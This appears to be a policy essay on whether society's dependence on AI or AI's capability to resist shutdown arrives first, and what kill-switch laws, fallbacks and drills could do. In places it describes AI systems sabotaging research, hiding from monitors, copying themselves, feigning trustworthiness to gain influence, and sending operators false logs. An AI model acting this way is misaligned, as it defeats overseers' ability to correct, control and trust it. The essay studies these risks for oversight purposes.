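People already depend on many technologies that can't resist human control, such as email. For people to become dependent on a system, it only has to be useful while the alternatives decay. It doesn't have to be able to plan or hide. AI has been useful for years while far too weak to evade its operators, which is partly why Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble before most of the other properties he listed.

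Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers have reasons to replace people with AI besides the quality of the work. Employers who hire people must comply with minimum wages and safety standards and make social security contributions, while few equivalent rules apply to AI systems. They also suggest that economic growth could hide the change. People might keep getting richer while AI made a growing share of economic decisions, so no downturn would prompt them to reconsider.

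The uneven progress of AI supports this order too. METR's November update found that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training improves a skill fastest when a computer can check the result. A firm can delegate a great deal of checkable work, such as reconciling accounts, to a system that has poor judgment. But staying hidden for months from people who are searching would take judgment, and a system would get little practice at it. (Hacking is an exception, because a computer can easily check whether a break-in worked.)

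AI models also do less well on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore around three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tests. If the forecasting model starts from three hours, it predicts a 2,000-hour horizon in 34 months instead of 20.

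In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time, grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. He is right that an escape would be more like messy real work than a benchmark. But the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35%. OpenAI warns that staff may also have changed which tasks they delegate, which makes any trend in these figures hard to interpret.

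### The case for resistance first

The economy can't depend on a model that nobody outside its developer has used. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define "internal deployment" as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released. Automating AI research could give the leading company a growing advantage over its rivals, and selling the same model to everyone would give away part of that advantage.

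The known delays before release are short. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI may have used it for longer. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six weeks ahead of the public frontier would have a time horizon about a third longer, and a model six months ahead would have one about three times as long. A lead of that size would change which threshold comes first only if the two were already close together.

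The lead could grow if, as Delaney and colleagues expect, companies become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research because doing so would help their competitors. Internal models are also better placed to resist control. They often have access to security controls, model weights and the systems that train and test other models, and staff may run versions without the usual safety filters.

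Outsiders would find it hard to notice if an AI system used only inside a company became able to resist control. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix problems in released products, and that internal use removes this pressure. They add that unclear boundaries between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let systems already in use escape the rules.

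AI may also be speeding up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though with little confidence.

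The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index behind the estimate also favours tasks that are easy to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models, so someone who watched only public releases could reasonably have missed it.

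If each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, a 2,000-hour horizon would arrive in about 16 months instead of 20. But faster research would do little to help a hospital retrain its staff or a regulator approve a device. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks on AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks on automating the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. The capability to resist control comes first if AI progress has few bottlenecks and automation has many. METR's study gives some support to the first condition, and the evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly supports the second.

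### The order of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its model Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. The company keeps Agent-2 in-house and uses it for AI research. In July, it releases a cheap, weaker version of the next model.

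By September, a far more capable model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging research that might expose it. Staff find only circumstantial evidence of this. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3, but in October a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. (The scenario also has an alternative ending, in which OpenBrain slows down.) People could probably still "pull the plug" on Agent-4's successor in December, the last month in which they have a plausible chance of keeping control. The successor is released to the public and begins to transform the economy only in 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, forecasts superintelligence by early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy by about 2029.

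So economic dependence comes last, but an overseer can become unwilling to stop a system well before the economy needs it. The committee reaches this entrenchment point in October, about two months before the AI can resist, because it won't order a shutdown on the evidence it has. It fears losing a lead over China, and it would fear that even if no business had ever bought an AI model.

The scenario's details deserve less confidence than its general mechanism. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but that more detail makes any story less likely to be true. In its August update, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the early 2026 chapter, on the automation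 of coding, had been accurate, but it saw no sign of the predicted merger of Chinese AI projects.

The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they estimate when AI could acquire an ability if no overseer slowed development. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, though only by weeks, and longer slowdowns would delay the resistance point further.

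### Dependence inside AI companies

An AI company may become dependent on its own models long before a hospital does. The AI Futures Project's main milestone, the "automated coder", is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group uses this milestone to track capability, but a company that reached it would also lose a great deal by shutting its AI down. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

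The August update includes a calculation of the same form as the timing model. Kokotajlo guesses that AI now makes coding at AI companies twice as fast as it would be without AI, a gain of 1 (the speed multiple minus one). He guesses that this gain doubles every five months. The milestone requires coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and arrive in spring 2028. The illustrative date for a 2,000-hour horizon is only a few months later. Both dates rest on guesses, so their closeness proves little, but the same skill at writing and running software contributes to both milestones.

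OpenAI has produced a rare direct measure of this kind of dependence. iXBT reports that the company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team, or 30% of the team's computing power. Such large sacrifices suggest that the agents are worth far more to researchers than a chatbot is to the average office.

Even so, the company accepted an 11-day suspension of its most capable models' internal tool use that autumn. The survey would be worth repeating after each new model, with an added question about a six-month suspension.

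### Why the order may not be fixed

The two thresholds are linked, since better models also attract more customers. The August update finds that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue is growing about tenfold a year. That means it doubles about every 3.6 months, the same pace reported for METR's time horizon. If the shutdown cost grew as fast as revenue, entrenchment would come first whenever that cost had to grow less than 50-fold to reach its threshold.

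The group expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. A 16-fold increase in revenue would then take 17 to 21 months, about the same as the 20 months to a 2,000-hour horizon. Revenue is a poor measure of the shutdown cost, but these figures are a reason not to be certain that one threshold must come long before the other.

Partial resistance also makes entrenchment happen sooner, as the worked example showed. In the timing model, if a system defeats half of all attempts to control it, the cost has to double one fewer time before the system is entrenched. If the cost doubles every year, entrenchment arrives 12 months sooner.

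A system might wait until people depend on it before resisting control. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't try to leave its data centre, because people keep giving it more responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy. Its successor could attempt a coup but prefers to gain influence while people can still stop it. To overseers, this would look just like entrenchment arriving first. They would see a helpful system that they relied on more each month, and would learn how well it could resist only when they tried to switch it off. Real systems may never be this patient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have prioritized their test scores over their own survival.

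Warning incidents can move either threshold. After that attack, ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing, so there was no sign of people becoming less dependent, but OpenAI tightened its monitoring. If better monitoring quadrupled the time horizon a system needed to survive, resistance would come about seven months later. If an incident instead persuaded firms to keep fallbacks that halved the shutdown cost, entrenchment would come one doubling time later, anywhere from three months to nearly two years. The incidents of 2026 have probably delayed resistance more than entrenchment.

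### The answer at each level of shutdown

For a single model version, the capability to resist control will usually come first, if either threshold comes at all. Most versions are replaced before many people become unable to manage without them, and competing models are nearly as good. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Claude Fable 5.2 was eight days old at the time. A customer who loses either model can buy the other and hardly notice the difference. The exceptions are companion models with devoted users, and a version so far ahead of its predecessor that withdrawing it would give up an important lead. The committee in *AI 2027* faces the second case and keeps the new version,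 although the old one is ready to replace it.

Stopping one developer's models is harder, but entrenchment probably still comes after the capability to resist control while several companies sell models of similar quality. The Pentagon succeeded in replacing Claude, though it took seven months. The order could change quickly if one company pulled ahead and then released its models, because customers would redesign their work around abilities that no rival offered.

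Entrenchment has a better chance of coming first if an overseer wants to stop all frontier models, because no rival's model can serve as a fallback. But the capability to resist also comes earliest in this case, since only one model has to survive. Entrenchment is probably ahead for organisations that have already given up their human expertise. For the economy as a whole, the two thresholds are about equally likely to come first.

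Much depends on which models an order to halt AI would cover. The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American leaders. If the order halted only the most capable models and left seven-month-old ones available to everyone, most customers would lose little, and entrenchment would be a long way off. But such a halt would be useful only if the danger were confined to the newest models.

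### The answer in different sectors

AI is likely to become able to resist control at about the same time in every sector, because a model that escapes from a software company is outside everyone's control. Sectors differ in how soon AI becomes entrenched in them and in how much access their systems give a model that is trying to resist.

In defence, AI will probably become entrenched before it can resist control. Military procurement is slow, as *AI 2027* also assumes, but removing a system during a war risks defeat as well as lost working time. The Pentagon kept using Claude in operations against Iran until replacements were ready. Classified networks should also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. If armed forces gave AI control of weapons, both thresholds would come sooner.

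Economic entrenchment and the capability to resist control are likely to arrive closest together in *software*. Programmers adopted agents early, and the agents work directly with code, passwords and servers, which a system would need to escape. AI companies are the extreme case, because they have the strongest models and may need them most. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time when they monitor the training of other models, but only 25% when they write code for running models. Staff may therefore rely on AI to monitor other models before they rely on it to build them, which would make problems harder to notice both before and during a shutdown.

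People can become attached to consumer chatbots long before the systems can resist control, as GPT-4o's users did. But most people would accept losing a chatbot if they believed it was dangerous, so attachment alone probably won't push a whole country past the entrenchment point. It is more likely to delay action when the evidence is weak or when the victims are the users themselves.

Hospitals and electricity grids adopt AI slowly, so an AI system could well become able to resist control before they depend on AI. Their manual procedures would then still work, and a government could order a broad shutdown without cutting off power or emergency care. Late adoption in a few critical services may therefore matter more to which threshold comes first overall than rapid adoption everywhere else.

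### What would favour each order

Some observations would help to settle the question before either threshold arrives.

| What to watch | Sign that entrenchment is ahead | Sign that resistance is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown drills | Fallbacks take longer to start each year, or fail | Fallbacks still work, even as AI use grows |
| Critical services | Hospitals, grid operators and armed forces stop training people to work without AI | These services keep trained people in practice |
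| Release of new models | Customers get the strongest models within weeks | Companies keep their strongest models in-house for a year or more |
| Long tasks | Spending on AI soars while success on messy real work stalls | Agents finish months of real work, including work that needs judgment |
| Staged escapes | Staff find the agents within hours | Agents stay hidden for weeks from people who are looking |
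| A real emergency | Officials have good evidence of danger but won't order a shutdown | Officials order a shutdown and it fails |

Shutdown drills would reveal the most for the least money, because they measure the cost of a shutdown directly, without assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Staged escapes, like those OpenAI ran before it resumed training in October, are the closest equivalent for testing AI's ability to resist control.

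Some of these signs would also be invisible to people outside the AI companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public can't judge the risks because they know too little about how companies use their own models. A government can check whether its hospitals still have working fallbacks, but it can't find out how much more capable developers' internal models are than the ones on sale unless the developers tell it.

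## When control measures have to be in place

Overseers can't wait to find out which threshold comes first, because most control measures take months or years to build. A measure's *lead time* is the time between deciding on it and having it work. To have a measure ready before either threshold, overseers need to begin by

latest start = earlier threshold − lead time

Suppose a measure has a lead time of 18 months. In the earlier illustration, AI could resist a shutdown after 28 months and entrenchment came after 48, so overseers have 10 months left to start. If entrenchment comes after 12 months instead, they should have started six months ago.

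To be ready in both cases, an overseer needs a measure that takes 12 months or less, so a quick, imperfect measure can be more useful than a thorough one that arrives too late. If she thought the two cases equally likely and averaged their deadlines, she would plan to start in two months, which is in time for one case but eight months late for the other.

She can also delay entrenchment. In the case where it comes after 12 months, the shutdown cost doubles every six months. If firms set up fallbacks that halved that cost within the 12 months, entrenchment would come after 18 months instead, and a measure that takes 18 months to put in place would be ready just in time if started today.

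### Consent and force

Some measures work only if people agree to use them. A law that lets a regulator withdraw models needs legislators willing to pass it and officials willing to invoke it, so it has to be in place before the entrenchment point. Other measures depend on technical force. An off switch built into computer chips has to be in place before a system can defeat or evade it, and that deadline doesn't depend on whether businesses have adopted AI.

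Many measures need both. Suppose legislators take 12 months to pass a law requiring such chips, and manufacturers take another six to install them (a very optimistic figure). If entrenchment comes after 12 months and resistance after 28, legislators who began today could pass the law just in time. But the switch would start working only in month 18, when overseers would no longer be willing to press it. It would help only if it worked automatically, or if something else had made a shutdown less damaging.

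Real lead times are often much longer than 18 months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. By contrast, the US government's order against Fable 5 took effect on the day Anthropic received it, because officials used export control powers they already had.

### Acting before anyone knows the harm

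David Collingridge described the basic difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on cars, which worried most about the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

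The US Senate faced this dilemma on 16 September 2026. Senator John Kennedy asked to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the United States. Senator Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology first. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay.

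Paul's objection has some merit, because rules written early can target the wrong thing. A law that covers only models that are very expensive to train would not apply to a cheap model that can copy itself between servers, as a small open model already has in tests. But his remedy depends on Congress being as free to act after the study as before it. If the cost of a shutdown doubled every year, a two-year study would have to produce evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown four times as costly.

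Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, that favours measures that limit the disruption a shutdown would cause over measures that depend on predicting the danger correctly. For example, a hospital that can still work without AI can shut its AI systems down in response to a danger that nobody foresaw.

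### Promises that become painful to keep

Overseers might try to escape the dilemma by promising now to act later, once they have the evidence. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why such promises fail. A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best one to announce today but not the best one to follow later.

In their example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people expect that once the houses are up, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood. So they build, and the government pays for the dam.

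Hospitals could treat a promised AI shutdown the same way. If a government announced that it would stop dangerous models whatever the disruption, a prudent hospital that believed the announcement would keep staff who can work without them. A hospital that doubted this promise would save the cost of those staff. If enough hospitals did without them, a shutdown would endanger so many patients that the government would back down, as those hospitals had expected.

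The government could avoid this by acting before the economy depends on AI, for example by requiring fallbacks from the start. Or it could pass a rule that takes effect without a new decision. A rule is only a partial solution, though, since legislators can repeal it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

A policy change at Anthropic is a useful test of this theory. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over competitors, but would not necessarily stop if it lacked one.

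Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

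The theory predicts that a promise will weaken as keeping it becomes more expensive, even if the danger is as great as ever. Anthropic's change to its rule largely fits this prediction. Anthropic did not claim that advanced AI had turned out to be safer than it thought in 2023. It already had competitors then, but by the time it changed the rule, it had far more revenue to lose to them. The rule had not yet forced it to stop training a model.

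Part of the change could still reflect honest learning, particularly about how little the tests could prove, and the reasons for it may be good. Time-inconsistent decisions usually look sensible to the people making them, which is why others can predict them. OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception in 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

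Anthropic could still slow down after dropping the promise, as it did when it delayed pretraining later in the year. But a developer is not bound by a commitment that it writes, interprets and can rewrite itself, so a binding rule would have to come from someone else.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million to rent, and if the company offers the system to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

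Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a model answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. The department would have to consider graduated responses, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

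The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Others could come before any serious harm, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. Anadolu notes that the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

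Developers already have much of the required ability for models that run on their own servers. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models within hours in June. The bill would add a process set out in law, which Anthropic had asked for, and ways to reduce a danger without a full shutdown.

The bill has a serious flaw, because it would give the government power over a model only after customers had spent a great deal on it, when stopping it would be more disruptive. On a literal reading, a model launched in June 2026 would not be covered until at least January 2027, because it earned nothing in 2025. The bill also leaves out models that a developer keeps for its own use, which are often the most capable. Homeland Security could correct these problems, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

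Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies another gap. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even though that attack made the bill famous. A covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for violating the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so the larger fine would take less than one-sixth of its revenue. A company that cared only about money could pay it and keep the model running. But the attorney general could also seek a court order, which few companies would want to defy.

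Above all, the bill would give officials a clearer power to stop a model but would not require them to use it. It says the secretary "may order" a company to act, so the secretary would still have to decide whether to do so when the cost of acting was highest. To bind the government, Congress would have to require an order after certain incidents, or adopt the earlier idea of licences that lapse unless officials renew them.

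### Who holds the switch

The AI Emergency Button Act would leave activation to the developers. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, sets out the choice between the two bills. Giving the government control of the switch would give it an extraordinary power over private companies, while giving developers control would leave the final safeguard to firms racing one another to build stronger models. Developers would probably know about a fault sooner, but they may have the wrong incentives, because they would lose revenue by using the switch and couldn't pay for all the harm.

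Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would stop, and when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act formally answers all three questions, but its triggers are very broad. For example, an agent that fakes a result to please a customer is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Agents do things like this often enough that a secretary who wanted to act against a company could usually find grounds. The order has to be proportionate, but a court might take months to decide whether it was.

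*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that June's order against Anthropic revealed an enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. The great advantage of this shutdown power is that it is available now. But if officials use it for weak reasons, companies and courts will resist it more, and it may be harder to use when the reasons are strong.

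Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a government off switch for any communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if abused. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of fears about free speech. A narrow trigger would reduce both the danger from abuse and the disruption from a mistaken order, as would having orders expire after a week unless a court extends them.

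Thierer also expects a mandatory switch to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and doing no more. That is a good reason to test the switch. If a company has to demonstrate every few months that it can stop a model, officials can see whether the switch works instead of relying on a certificate.

His argument about lost innovation is weaker here. He compares AI with commercial drones, which he says failed to become widespread in the United States because of years of approvals and paperwork. The drone rules restricted flights from the start, whereas a shutdown requirement imposes little burden until somebody uses it, at least for models on the developer's own servers. It would be much more restrictive for open models, which a developer can't recall.

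Some supporters say shutdown rules would increase adoption. Gary Barlet told ITPro that organisations invest more readily when they understand the safety requirements, and that the right safeguards can increase confidence. If so, the rules would also make a shutdown more disruptive. Customers who trust a model because the government can shut it down may come to rely on it so heavily that the government won't shut it down. A shutdown mechanism therefore needs fallbacks.

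### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he'll have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into law. The Senate's refusal to fast-track Kennedy's bill is weak evidence of its chances, because a single objection is enough to block that procedure.

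Lawmakers are also revising the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on oversight of frontier developers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. These requirements would cover some of the internal use that the AI Kill Switch Act misses.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September setting up an expert panel, which will consider a kill switch among other options. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that he had vetoed a bill requiring one nearly two years earlier, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That may have been a fair criticism of the bill, but the state has since lost nearly two years of lead time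 and is still only studying its options.

The EU has gone furthest in law. If the European Commission has serious concerns about a general-purpose model, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its second-quarter 2026 rate for a full year, 3% would be about $1.4 billion, or 70 days of the largest American daily fine. But the Commission can't make a developer stop running its model in California, and it too can choose not to act.

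| Measure | Who could order a stop | Must anyone act? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | No | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | No | Introduced in both chambers; Senate fast-track blocked |
| California's executive order | Nobody yet | No | Panel to study the options |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, for the EU market | No | In force |

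### From an order to an actual stop

Officials can use their legal authority to stop an AI system only if they know what to switch off. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that people can stop a system at several levels, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a data centre. Broader actions affect more bystanders. Before giving an order, officials have to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them. Even finding the source can be hard. OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

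An agent may also keep working after losing access to one model. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its memory and tools. If OpenAI cut off a harness, it could switch to Anthropic's model, then to one from a Chinese company. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the internet would be certain to work. Most cases wouldn't require that, because a harness does nothing without a model, and developers could share details of a dangerous harness and all refuse to serve it, provided they had arranged this beforehand.

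Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the electricity to a data centre running a rogue AI. They place this last of six escalating responses, after monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre and forcing network companies to disconnect it. Officials would first have to find the right building, and backup generators might then keep it running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent incidents.

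Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented computers. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and sends its owners false logs. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because it has no control over the adapted version. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either, because the firm wouldn't earn $500 million from the agent and the developer isn't operating it. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

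Some technical measures would be available sooner than others. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets a customer halt one or all of its agents and blocks the credentials they need. A company could install this within months, though it would cover only the agents it knows about. The article also describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security for chips that run only with valid authorisation. These could make shutdown the default, as lapsing licences would, but manufacturers would have to redesign their chips, and existing ones would keep working for years. If AI becomes able to resist control in 20 months, the new chips would almost certainly arrive too late to cover most of the world's computing power.

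### Making a shutdown affordable

Measures that reduce the shutdown cost avoid much of this difficulty, because organisations can start on them without deciding whether any model is dangerous. But fallbacks cost money every year, and a shutdown may never come. Suppose the hypothetical insurer pays $300,000 a year to keep its two underwriters in practice. They would save it about $2 million in a 30-day shutdown, so they are financially worth keeping if the yearly chance of such a shutdown is above 15%. Most insurers would guess a lower chance and let them go. However, the underwriters also make it easier for a government to stop a dangerous model. That benefits everyone, but insurers have no reason to count that benefit, which is the usual argument for making a precaution compulsory.

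Financial regulators already require something similar. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms prepare exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm has to document and test its plan, identify alternatives, and show how it would move the work to another provider or back in-house without disrupting its business. These requirements should also apply when a bank buys access to an AI model for such a function.

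DORA was designed for the failure of a supplier, so a bank could satisfy it by planning to move from one developer's model to another's. That plan works if only one developer has to stop. To prepare for a halt to all frontier models, regulators would have to require at least one fallback that doesn't use any of them.

American banking rules add a way to enforce the planning. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write "living wills", which explain how each could fail without a public rescue or wider collapse. Regulators can reject a plan that isn't credible. If the bank doesn't fix the plan, they can make the bank hold more capital, restrict its growth and eventually force it to sell parts of the business. In April 2016 regulators jointly rejected the plans of five large banks.

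This approach partly solves time inconsistency, because the penalty comes in ordinary times and mainly hurts the bank. A health regulator could credibly threaten to bar a hospital that failed its annual shutdown drill from adding more AI until it passed, whereas a threat to switch off the hospital's AI in an emergency would be less credible.

But a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, Swiss officials had a plan for winding it up, but they feared that using the plan might spread the panic. They instead arranged a takeover by the bank's rival UBS, with large public guarantees. People could likewise abandon an untried plan for stopping AI. Annual drills would help, since a hospital, unlike a bank, can practise most of its plan for stopping AI without destroying itself.

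### Keeping AI out of some functions

Governments could also limit dependence directly by restricting AI in critical functions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A ban makes sense there because a mistake could be irreversible and delegating the decision to AI has little benefit.

A ban would be much harder to justify in a hospital, where patients could die if a useful model were kept out. Thierer makes a similar complaint about drones, which deliver blood to remote villages in some African countries but not in the United States. A hospital could instead be allowed to use AI for any function it had shown it could run for 30 days without AI. It would get the benefits of AI and lose permission only if its staff fell out of practice.

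Regular practice without AI can also harm patients. If AI accounts for the difference in detection rates between examinations with and without it in the Polish colonoscopy study, a hospital that did one in ten examinations without AI would miss adenomas in about three more patients per thousand. But the practice might prevent the larger loss of skill that the study suggests. Hospitals could reduce the harm by having a second doctor review the examinations done without AI.

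Restrictions like these are quickest to put in place where AI is barely used. An electricity company can keep its manual procedures with some training and a few drills, but restoring them after ten years without them could require a new workforce. So regulators should probably start with the slowest adopters, even though the fastest ones look more urgent.

### Measures worth having under either order

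The formula for p*, the probability of danger above which a shutdown is worthwhile, shows how these measures work together. In the earlier worked example, an overseer who estimated the probability of danger at 15% left a system running because p* was 40%. The table below varies the shutdown cost and the chance of success and keeps that example's other figures.

| | Half of attempts succeed | Three-quarters succeed |
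|---|---|---|
| Shutdown costs $1 trillion | 40% | 16% |
| Shutdown costs $0.5 trillion | 20% | 8% |

If fallbacks halve the cost, p* is still 20%. If better monitoring and containment instead raise the success rate to three-quarters, p* is 16%. Neither change is enough alone, but with both, p* falls to 8% and she should order the shutdown.

Fallbacks and drills are therefore worth having whichever threshold comes first. They postpone entrenchment if that is closer. If resistance is closer, they let overseers act on weaker evidence while a shutdown would still work. They would be of some use even after AI could resist control, because a country that could run its hospitals and power grid without AI could disconnect them from a system it had failed to stop.

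Better monitoring is also useful whether economic entrenchment or the capability to resist control comes first. It gives overseers who are reluctant to act stronger evidence, and it makes it harder for a system to evade detection. Mandatory incident reports would share that evidence beyond the developer, but the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit is far too long for an attack that lasts three days.

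The value of the other measures depends more on which comes first. Binding triggers matter most if entrenchment does, since they replace a decision that overseers would be unwilling to make. If the capability to resist comes first, a shutdown ordered by a late trigger would fail. Chips that need authorisation help most against a system that could resist, because they make a shutdown easier to enforce. They add little if officials would renew every permission to avoid disruption. Both measures are still worth starting on, but they take too long to put in place to be a good first line of defence.

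Shutdown drills have the shortest lead time. A hospital or ministry could run one next month under its existing authority, and the results would show which functions need a fallback first.
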